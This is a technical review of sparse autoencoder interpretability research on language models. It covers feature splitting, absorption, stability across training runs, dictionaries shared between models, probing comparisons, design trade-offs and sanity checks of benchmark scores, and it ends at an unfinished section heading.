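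Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the text. The researchers checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. Common elements almost always had a feature, and rare ones did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features that ever fire:

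| Dictionary | Features that fire | 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If the SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, its training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features.

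The loss function may explain this pattern. Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a feature that reduces the loss on only one token in a billion lowers the average by a billionth of that reduction. The available features therefore go to common concepts first. This is inconvenient for safety applications, because the behaviour that someone most wants to find may be rare in ordinary text.

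It remains unclear whether a concept has to be common in the model's training data or in the SAE's to get a feature. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell because they trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Claude's training data.

### How large a unit should be

A larger dictionary also divides concepts that a smaller one already has, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one feature for San Francisco. The middle dictionary has two more specific features in its place, and the largest has eleven. This makes it hard to say how many concepts the model has, because the count depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose.

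Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that splitting is unlikely to stop at some dictionary size large enough to contain the model's basic units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones), and they tested completeness and atomicity separately.

Completeness has been tested by adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The error should fall if the smaller SAE lacks the feature's information, and rise if it already has it, because the sum then counts that information twice. Suppose the true value along some direction is 1 and the smaller SAE gives 0.9, for a squared error of 0.01. Adding a second feature that also contributes 0.9 brings the total to 1.8 and the squared error to 0.64.

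Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Many features from the larger SAEs reduced the error when added to a smaller one, especially those whose directions were unlike any already in it. Small SAEs therefore miss some information entirely, rather than just representing it coarsely. Similarly, the two larger SAEs for Claude contain a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest.

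Other features in the larger SAEs did not add new information, and some of them resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once. Splitting can't explain these, because a split feature should resemble only the one it came from. Leask and colleagues think they are combinations of features, and give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, with two active on a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for every combination, with only one active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though "blue square" adds nothing to "blue" and "square".

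To find out whether real features are combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It rebuilds each direction from a few simpler ones. An "Einstein" feature broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The parts that the meta-SAEs found tended to resemble features from smaller dictionaries.

Making a dictionary larger adds concepts that smaller ones miss, but it also adds unnecessary combinations, so no size obviously avoids both problems. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

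The evidence against completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomic units. A meta-SAE shows that one direction is close to a sum of others, but it doesn't test how the model uses that direction. Later layers might respond to the Einstein direction as a whole, much as the Kobe Bryant feature had a large effect of its own when Claude worked out which state he played in. To settle the question, one would have to replace a feature with its supposed parts during a run, leave some of them out, and check whether the model's answers change as expected from the parts left out.

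### Absorption

Splitting can be harmless, because someone who finds all the pieces can add them together. Absorption, in which a narrower feature takes over some of a general feature's cases, is a more serious problem. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named it and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

An example shows how the penalty causes it. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" by the direction (1, 0) and "lion" by (0, 1). The activation on "lamp" is (1, 0), and on "lion" it is (1, 1), because "lion" also starts with L. Two dictionaries can each rebuild both vectors exactly. The last column uses the penalty from the SAE's loss, with λ = 0.1.

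| Dictionary | "L" direction | "Lion" direction | Active on "lamp" | Active on "lion" | Penalty on "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | "L" at 1 | "L" at 1 and "lion" at 1 | 0.20 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | "L" at 1 | "Lion" at 1.41 | 0.14 |

The absorbed dictionary needs only one active feature on "lion" and has the lower loss, so training pushes toward it. The encoder can keep the "L" feature off on that word by using the weights (1, −1), which give 1 on "lamp" and 0 on "lion". A researcher who reads the texts that activate this feature will see "lamp", "letter" and "lake", and will conclude that it stands for words that start with L, because none of those texts show the exception. The "lion" feature also contains part of the "L" direction, so ablating it would remove information about the word's first letter as well as about the animal.

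Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four features when they fired independently. When one feature fired only if another did, the SAE produced this kind of absorption but left the remaining two features intact.

They then found a real case in Gemma 2 2B. One Gemma Scope SAE has a feature that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which activates a separate feature. To see which features the model used, they had it complete a spelling exercise with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T". When the word was "short", ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they repeated the ablation after removing the part of that feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", which showed that the "short" feature was supplying the first letter.

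This feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as the main feature typically does, so it contributes a similar amount. A researcher who compared only directions could easily overlook it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds from public collections. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer features active at once. First letters are an extreme case, because every token has one and thousands of narrower features can absorb it. But the same conditions hold wherever one concept implies another, so a feature for deception could fail to fire on a particular kind of fraud, just as the S feature fails to fire on "short".

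### Whether the same features return

If the features in a dictionary are the ones the model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. They did this once by encoder weights and once by direction, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

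Two SAEs of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, and longer training increased the overlap.

Some features that appear in only one run are meaningful. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 on the detection test, but the closest feature in the other SAE was unrelated. A feature with a clear description may therefore not appear in another run, and every run leaves out some features that a person would find meaningful.

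In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 TopK SAEs for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many other runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of those runs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. This test is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder and lets several features share a match, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

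The unstable features matter less to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to both. The unstable features also tend to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively.

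The type of SAE has a large effect on stability, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they compared several designs with about 60 active features each:

| SAE | Stable features | Unstable features | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 72% | 2.8% | 88% |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but has the poorest reconstruction. More training doesn't eliminate instability in TopK SAEs, where the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. But the researchers could avoid the trade-off between stability and reconstruction by pooling features from many runs and building a new SAE from those most likely to recur. After brief training, it recovered nearly the usual explained variance.

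Some features may not reappear in a second run because different sets of directions can cover the same space. For example, three directions 120° apart can rebuild any vector in their plane. If all three turn by 60°, they still can, but each new direction is now 60° from the nearest old one, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so no feature has a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features of two runs lay largely in the same region of the activation space, although the individual directions differed.

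The effect also appeared in synthetic data where 80 concepts had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. SAEs found the 80 again in nearly every run, but the other 20 only about a quarter of the time. A shared region is therefore enough to cause instability, though it may not be the only cause. In GPT-2, this region is fairly large. The unstable features effectively spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones.

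Stability across seeds is useful evidence that a feature reflects something in the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of the features was stable, although descriptions of the features could still score well. But a stable feature can still be wrong. Absorption lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every run could learn a feature for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short".

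### One dictionary for several models

A stricter question is whether different models can use the same features. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary on four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and set of directions, since their activation spaces differ. The models share a single list of features, so feature 500 should respond to the same thing in all four.

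During training, all four models process the same text. Half of the time, the sum of their activations, with each model's first scaled to the same length, determines which features are active. The rest of the time, the activations of one randomly chosen model determine this for all four. Another loss term penalizes errors in reconstructing one model's activations from the feature activations of another.

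The shared dictionary retained 96.6% of the explained variance of SAEs trained separately for each model. When 128 features were selected separately for each model, all four models had about 59 in common on average. A shared feature's activations correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of matched features from separately trained SAEs.

Feature descriptions also transferred between models. On FADE, the clarity, responsiveness and purity scores in one model correlated at about 0.92 with the same scores in another. Faithfulness, which concerns a feature's effect on the output, correlated at only 0.37. Shared features therefore seem to match much better in when they fire than in how they affect the output, and Ognev and colleagues claim only a partial match in function. Many of the descriptions were also poor, and only 17% of those written for the shared features reached the researchers'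 threshold for clarity in at least one model.

The agreement is partly a product of the training, just as an alignment penalty makes image and text features fire together. The researchers' best response to this problem was to test the features on new models. They trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze the list of features and gave the fourth model only a new encoder and new directions. On average, the shared features explained about 98% as much of the fourth model's variance as an SAE trained separately on that model.

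This is consistent with the results on random seeds. Joint training can produce one list of features that serves several models, even though separate training with different seeds doesn't lead to one particular list. Ognev and colleagues repeated their training with three seeds, and the explained variance differed by no more than 0.003. But two dictionaries can reconstruct equally well with different features, so this doesn't settle whether the shared list is unique. They also used only small models and trained on English text at a single depth.

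### How many features a concept takes

In the ideal dictionary, one feature is enough to recognise a concept. K-sparse probing measures how close a real dictionary comes, using a classifier that may use only k features:

1. Collect labelled examples, such as tokens that start with L and tokens that don't, and record the activation of every feature on them.
2. Train a linear classifier on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, and keep the k features with the largest weights.
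3. Train a new classifier on those k features alone.
4. Test it on examples it has not seen, and repeat with larger values of k.

Suppose that of 100 tokens starting with L, 70 have a lowercase l and 30 have a capital, and the dictionary has a perfect feature for each kind. A classifier that uses one feature (k = 1) finds the 70 lowercase tokens with no false positives, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.7 and its F1 score is 0.82. With both features (k = 2), the F1 score is 1. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair of L features in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They treat an increase in F1 of more than 0.03 from one additional feature as a sign of splitting.

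Absorption is harder to detect. If the main feature catches 90 of the 100 tokens and ten narrow features each catch one of the rest, adding one narrow feature raises the F1 score only from 0.947 to 0.953. The curve rises so gradually that the increase is easy to mistake for noise.

Chanin and colleagues therefore count absorption separately. They look for tokens on which none of the k features fires, but which a linear probe trained directly on the model's activations still classifies correctly. Such a token counts as absorption if ablating one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and that feature's direction points partly along the probe's. They think this method undercounts absorption, because it misses cases in which several features share the role or the main feature fires weakly.

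Broader concepts can be spread across more features than first letters are, as Mueller and colleagues found for tense and sentiment. A description of any one of those features then covers only part of how the dictionary represents the concept.

### Comparison with ordinary probes

Chanin and colleagues also compared single features with the ordinary probes for first letters. No SAE in the Gemma Scope collection matched the probes. In SAEs with few active features per token, the letter features produced few false positives but missed many words. With more active features per token, they missed fewer words but produced more false positives. The comparison is demanding because a probe learns from labels and can use any direction, whereas a single feature has only the direction the SAE learned.

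*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) tested SAEs under conditions more likely to favor them. It compared classifiers trained on SAE features with standard methods when examples were few, classes were unbalanced, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data. If features correspond to real concepts, they should help most when the labels give little guidance. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but choosing the best method for each dataset from a set that included them brought no consistent gain over choosing from the standard methods alone.

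Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in 2025 for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary linear probes worked well even on kinds of request missing from their training data, where classifiers that used a few SAE features did worse. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

These results are a serious problem for anyone who planned to use features as monitors. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend SAEs in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. They point out that the negative results concern concepts researchers had already named and labelled. The results therefore do not weaken Templeton and colleagues' argument that SAEs can find concepts nobody has thought of.

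The distinction is sound, but SAEs can still be criticised as tools for discovery. A dictionary that is incomplete and would look different after another run can still suggest a new concept, which a researcher can check by collecting labelled examples and using a probe. It is much harder to interpret a search that finds no feature for some dangerous behaviour. The model may not represent the behaviour, or the feature may be missing from the dictionary, as features for many of London's boroughs were.

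## Where the requirements conflict

A researcher training an SAE must choose its design, its dictionary size and how many features may be active at once. A choice that raises the score on one test often lowers the score on another. Similar conflicts arise when someone picks a single feature from a finished dictionary.

### Readability and control

Automated interpretability scores ignore a feature's effect on the output, so a dictionary could score well and still be of little use for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested how often the two go together. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, combining five designs with six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820. Each SAE received two scores:

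- Interpretability: the researchers scored 1,000 features with the detection test.
- Steering: the researchers took 100 of these features and amplified each one while the model followed ordinary instructions. They chose the best of six strengths on five instructions and graded the answers to five others. The grading followed AxBench, with scores from 0 to 2.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which checks for every pair of SAEs whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. It was 0.30 across all 4,005 pairs, so the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs and disagreed on 35%.

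Some of this weak correlation may come from differences in L0. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs only with others of similar L0, the average correlation was 0.17, with a 95% interval that included zero.

They then looked for the features that steer best, using a measure called Δ Token Confidence. It is the change in −ln p when a feature is amplified, where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, −ln p falls from 0.69 to 0.22, a change of −0.47. They ranked features by the size of this change, tried several groups and kept the one that steered best for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.13 to 0.33 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 in Qwen and from 0.14 to 0.29 in Gemma 2 9B. The gains are large, but the scores are still low on a scale that goes up to 2, and keeping the best of several groups probably inflates them a little.

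The paper reports a 52.5% improvement over Arad and colleagues' selection method. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over unselected features. Comparing the steering scores directly gives improvements of 41%, 37% and 13% for the three models.

After selection, the overall correlation with interpretability almost disappeared:

| SAEs compared | Correlation before selection | Correlation after selection |
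|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| L0 of about 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| L0 of about 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | −0.19 |
| TopK | 0.39 | 0.47 |

Each of the smaller groups contains only 15 or 18 SAEs, so their correlations are uncertain. TopK was the only group with a clear correlation after selection. Wang and colleagues suggest that interpretability may even be harmful among the best steering features, but none of the negative correlations in the study is clearly different from zero. The study also compares averages for whole dictionaries, so it can't show whether the more readable features within a dictionary steer worse.

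The evidence therefore shows that readability and control are nearly unrelated, which is a weaker finding than a trade-off between them. They still conflict in practice when someone wants to steer a concept and the feature with the best description has little effect. Wang and colleagues propose either training the SAE as usual and then selecting features by their effect, or training it for control as well as sparse reconstruction. Selection requires less work, but it can't help if the dictionary has no effective feature for the concept.

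### Sparsity, fidelity and general features

Researchers usually judge a new SAE design by how well it reconstructs activations at a given L0. This standard rewards absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases.

The firing rates in Chanin and colleagues' toy model make the reward easy to calculate. A general concept is present on 25% of inputs and a narrow one on 5%, always together with the general one. If their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input is (1, 0) when only the general concept is present and (1, 1) when both are. The clean and absorbed dictionaries are the same as in the "lamp" and "lion" example.

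| | Clean dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| General feature fires on | 25% of inputs | 20% of inputs |
| Narrow feature fires on | 5% of inputs | 5% of inputs |
| Average number of active features | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Average squared error with both features | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared error with the general feature alone | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, but the absorbed one has a sixth fewer active features on average. With any positive penalty λ per active feature, absorption lowers the average loss by 0.05λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places on 5% of inputs, and another feature can fill that place and reduce the reconstruction error. Some of a design's advantage in explained variance at the same L0 may therefore come from absorption.

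Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a way out and named it after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE puts its features in a fixed order and has to reconstruct each activation several times, using only the first m features each time:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and 𝓜 is a list of increasing sizes that ends with the full dictionary. The small dictionaries have room only for general features, which must fire on all their cases because no narrower feature is available to reconstruct the ones they miss. If the smallest dictionary in the example contains only the general feature, absorption raises its average error by 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.10. With λ = 0.1, absorption lowers the penalty by only 0.005, so training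 favours the clean dictionary.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with the smallest nested dictionary holding 2,048. At an L0 of 40, they compared as follows with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

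They also found a less artificial case of absorption in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had a "Lily" feature, but kept the general one intact.

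Matryoshka SAEs take about 50% longer to train, and their reconstructions are slightly worse, which matters most to someone who needs the exact activations. When the researchers ran the language model on the reconstructions, the Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the others at higher L0.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared seven designs in SAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of eight measures: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. This held mainly for an L0 between 40 and 200. Above 200, they were often no better than other designs, and their advantage on spurious correlation removal did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M.

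Two of those five wins, on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, are now weak evidence. Chanin (2026) audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using either metric at all. But the case for Matryoshka SAEs doesn't depend on those two wins. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the true directions are known, Matryoshka SAEs matched those directions best despite their poor explained variance.

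*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) tries to prevent absorption by disrupting, during training, the patterns in which words occur together. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses another problem that comes with good reconstruction, which is that activity concentrates in a few features. At an L0 of about 128, the most active tenth of a TopK SAE's features supplied 86% of the activation. A design called AEN-SAE spread the activation more evenly and left only about 3% of features dead, but explained somewhat less variance.

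### Coverage and the quality of each feature

Larger dictionaries contain more concepts, but their features can become less reliable. When Karvonen and colleagues increased dictionaries from 4,000 to 65,000 features, reconstruction and interpretability scores generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse in all of them, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. They trained every size on the same amount of text, so too little training may also have hurt the larger dictionaries.

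Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using images in which people had labelled concepts. They trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on vectors from CLIP and from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. One collection of labelled images has bird photographs, with labels for attributes such as a spotted breast, and the other has everyday scenes, with labels for the objects in them.

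For each label, they looked for a group of up to three features in which at least one fires when the label applies and none fires otherwise. The matching score is the group's F1 score. A larger dictionary makes accidental matches more likely, so they subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights.

A good match can still come from something that merely accompanies the attribute. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid to a spotted breast, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. In the everyday scenes they removed one kind of object. They then checked whether the matched features responded to the change:

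$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Δ_add is the share of image pairs in which the group for the added attribute switches on, minus the share in which it switches off. Δ_rem is the same difference for the removed attribute. In an invented example with 10 pairs, the "spotted" group switches on in 6 and never switches off, while the "solid" group switches off in 5 and on in 1. Then Δ_add is 0.6, Δ_rem is −0.4 and the score is 1.0. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds and 1 for the scenes, where no attribute is added.

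With CLIP, the effect of dictionary size depended on the type of SAE. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, coped best with larger dictionaries on the birds:

| SAE | Birds: matching score | Birds: response to edits | Scenes: response to edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Rises up to 2,048 features | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Falls beyond 512–1,024 |
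| BatchTopK | Peaks at 512 | Follows the matching score | Falls beyond 512–1,024 |
| JumpReLU | Dips at 256, then rises up to 4,096 | Roughly stable | Falls only at 4,096 |
| Matryoshka | Peaks at 256 | Follows the matching score | Rises up to 2,048, then levels off |

The TopK results on birds show the conflict most clearly, because the match with people's labels kept improving while the response to edits got worse. One possible reason is that a large dictionary has room for features that stand for a single species. If that species has a spotted breast, its feature will match the label "spotted breast" quite well. But if an edit removes the spots, the bird still looks like the same species, so the feature may keep firing.

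Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but their advice can't be used to choose a specific size for language models, whose dictionaries are far larger than any in this study. Part of the decline may also come from the limit of three features per label. If a larger dictionary divides "spotted breast" among ten features, a group of three will miss some of the edits even if all ten features are sound. The edits also test only what a feature responds to. The researchers call the test causal, but it changes the image, not the features, so it can't show how a feature affects a model's output.

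Matryoshka SAEs are only a partial solution. They tolerated larger dictionaries on the everyday scenes, but scored lower overall there than the other designs.

### Breadth and specificity

A feature that responds to a concept in every language and medium has more opportunities to fire on inputs that don't contain the concept. A narrow feature avoids most of these false positives but misses the concept in other forms.

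Suppose two hypothetical features are both described as "drought". A researcher tests them on English texts, Hindi texts and photographs. Each set has 100 items about droughts and 100 about related subjects, such as deserts and heatwaves. The firing rates below are invented.

| Items on which the feature fires | English texts | Hindi texts | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad feature, droughts | 90 | 80 | 70 |
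| Broad feature, related subjects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Narrow feature, droughts | 90 | 2 | 0 |
| Narrow feature, related subjects | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On English texts alone, both features have a sensitivity of 90%. The narrow feature has better specificity, at 98% against 90%, so a researcher who tested only English would prefer it. On all three forms together, the narrow feature's specificity is still 98%, but its sensitivity falls to 31%, while the broad feature scores 80% on both measures.

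Rewording the descriptions helps only the narrow feature, which has a specificity of 96% and a sensitivity of 90% when described as "drought in English text". Describing the broad feature as "drought and other hot or dry conditions" raises its specificity to 100%, because its false alarms now fit the description. But all 600 items now fit it too, and the feature fires on only 300 of them, so its sensitivity drops to 50%. A test that scores features against their own descriptions therefore favours narrow features, even those too narrow to be useful.

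The broad feature's specificity also depends on how common the related subjects are. If these subjects were ten times as common as droughts, the broad feature's specificity would fall from 80% to 29%, while the narrow feature's would be 82%.

Raising the threshold at which a feature counts as active may remove many false alarms, such as the Golden Gate Bridge feature's weak activations on other landmarks. But it would also lose some real cases, probably more of them in whichever form activates the feature least.

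Another option is to combine narrow features. If the dictionary also had features for droughts in Hindi and in photographs that were as good as the English one, the three together would catch about 90% of the items on droughts with a specificity of about 98%. Klotz and colleagues found that small groups of features consistently matched people's labels better than single features did. But finding every feature in the group requires examples of the concept in every form that matters, whereas a broad feature can respond to a form that nobody thought to test.

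### Detecting, steering and tracing

Someone who wants to detect a known concept should usually prefer the broad feature, or a group of narrow ones, and set the threshold according to how bad a false alarm would be. Fidelity matters little here, so it is worth losing two percentage points of explained variance by using a Matryoshka SAE to get a general feature with fewer gaps. L0 need not be very low either, since nobody has to read the other active features. Karvonen and colleagues found that a moderate L0 sometimes worked best for sparse probing.

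For steering, one effective and selective feature is enough, so coverage hardly matters once someone has found it. The interpretability score is a poor way to choose the SAE or the feature. Δ Token Confidence can shorten the list of candidates, but it measures only how much the next-token probabilities change, not whether they move towards the intended concept, so the researcher still has to test the effect and its side effects directly. Selective control may also favour a higher L0 than reading does. In SAEBench, RAVEL scores were best at an L0 above 400, perhaps because very sparse SAEs force several concepts into one feature.

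The requirements are hardest to reconcile when tracing a computation. At an L0 of 40, a prompt of 20 tokens activates about 800 features at a single layer, and at 400 it activates about 8,000, so a person following the steps needs a low L0. But a low L0 also makes reconstruction worse and absorption more common. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise across their tests. Narrow features do less harm in tracing than in detection, because a person can group those that play the same role on a given prompt. Absorption is harder to repair. If the feature for "short" also supplies the letter S, the trace goes straight from the word to the answer and skips the step in between. A Matryoshka SAE makes such gaps rarer, but it leaves slightly more of the activation unexplained, which may include part of the computation.

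## How far the test scores can be trusted

Researchers choose between SAE designs and dictionary sizes by comparing test scores. They cannot check these scores against the right answer, because nobody knows the underlying directions in a real language model.

When Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, they had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they relied on the training loss. Dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features, but the researchers didn't know how much error to accept in exchange for sparsity, or how to recognise a good compromise. When they tried a different sparsity penalty, the loss and similar measures improved but the features became less interpretable, for reasons they couldn't identify.

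Interpretability scores, sparse probing and RAVEL are closer than the loss to measuring what people want from features, but they are still proxies. Researchers can check a test by running it on cases where they know roughly what the score should be.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

An SAE that has learned very little should score badly. If it scores well, then a good score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

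- Frozen decoder. Every feature's direction stays at its random starting value, but the encoder still learns when each feature should fire.
- Partly frozen decoder. The directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- Frozen encoder. The encoder weights stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the directions.

They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and concluded that the baselines match full training. The headline scores are 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing with one feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL's combined score. But these numbers don't all come from the same baseline. The 0.69 is from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a partly frozen one, and neither did as well on the other test. The fuller results for BatchTopK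 SAEs are as follows:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions within 0.80 of their start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions within 0.90 of their start | 73% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Directions within 0.95 of their start | 69% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Directions frozen | 43% | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder weights frozen | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

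(With random directions drawn to resemble the model's activations, the frozen decoder reached 57%, 0.69 and 0.55.)

The partly frozen version can still learn a lot. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37°, so a feature that starts at a random direction r can end up at 0.8r + 0.6c, where c is any direction perpendicular to r. If c is the direction for a concept, the feature's cosine similarity with it is 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

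Korznikov and colleagues argue that the partly frozen version can't represent an arbitrary concept. They calculate that the chance of a given direction lying within 37° of any feature's starting direction is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but a feature can still contain much of a concept's direction. The RAVEL scores fit this explanation, because they fall as the limit on the features' movement tightens. With no movement allowed, the score is 0.56, not far above the 0.50 that an intervention can score by changing nothing.

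Freezing the directions also leaves the encoder free to learn when each feature fires, and the interpretability and probing tests depend only on when features fire. The frozen encoder is therefore the better baseline for these tests. It did worse, with a probing score of 0.64 and only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. Its probing score is still well above the 0.50 expected from guessing, probably because some of 73,728 random features will match almost any label by chance.

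It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match the fully trained SAEs. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, and explained more variance in all 30. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama, every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53 on RAVEL. The baselines did about as well there only because no version could edit the model's answers selectively.

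The evidence against reconstruction as a test is stronger. In one ordinary training run, explained variance reached 80% after a twentieth of the training and 86% by the end. At the 80% point, most directions had barely moved from their random start. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well before its directions have had much chance to match anything in the model. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

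### Features with the wrong directions

Chanin used harsher controls on a published SAE with 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B. One control had random weights throughout, with a threshold chosen to give the same L0 as the trained SAE. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the directions, so each feature fired on the same texts but had another feature's direction.

| Test | Trained | Directions shuffled | All weights random |
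|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Every test separated the trained SAE from the fully random one, which is somewhat reassuring after the results with partly frozen SAEs. But shuffling didn't change the probing or interpretability scores, so neither can be used as evidence of causal effect. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would keep its good description and high score even if steering with it made the model talk about tax law.

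The random SAE's dictionary has learned nothing, yet it scores 0.74 on probing, where guessing gets 0.50. Other probing scores should therefore be compared with 0.74 as well as with 0.50.

### Features from a random language model

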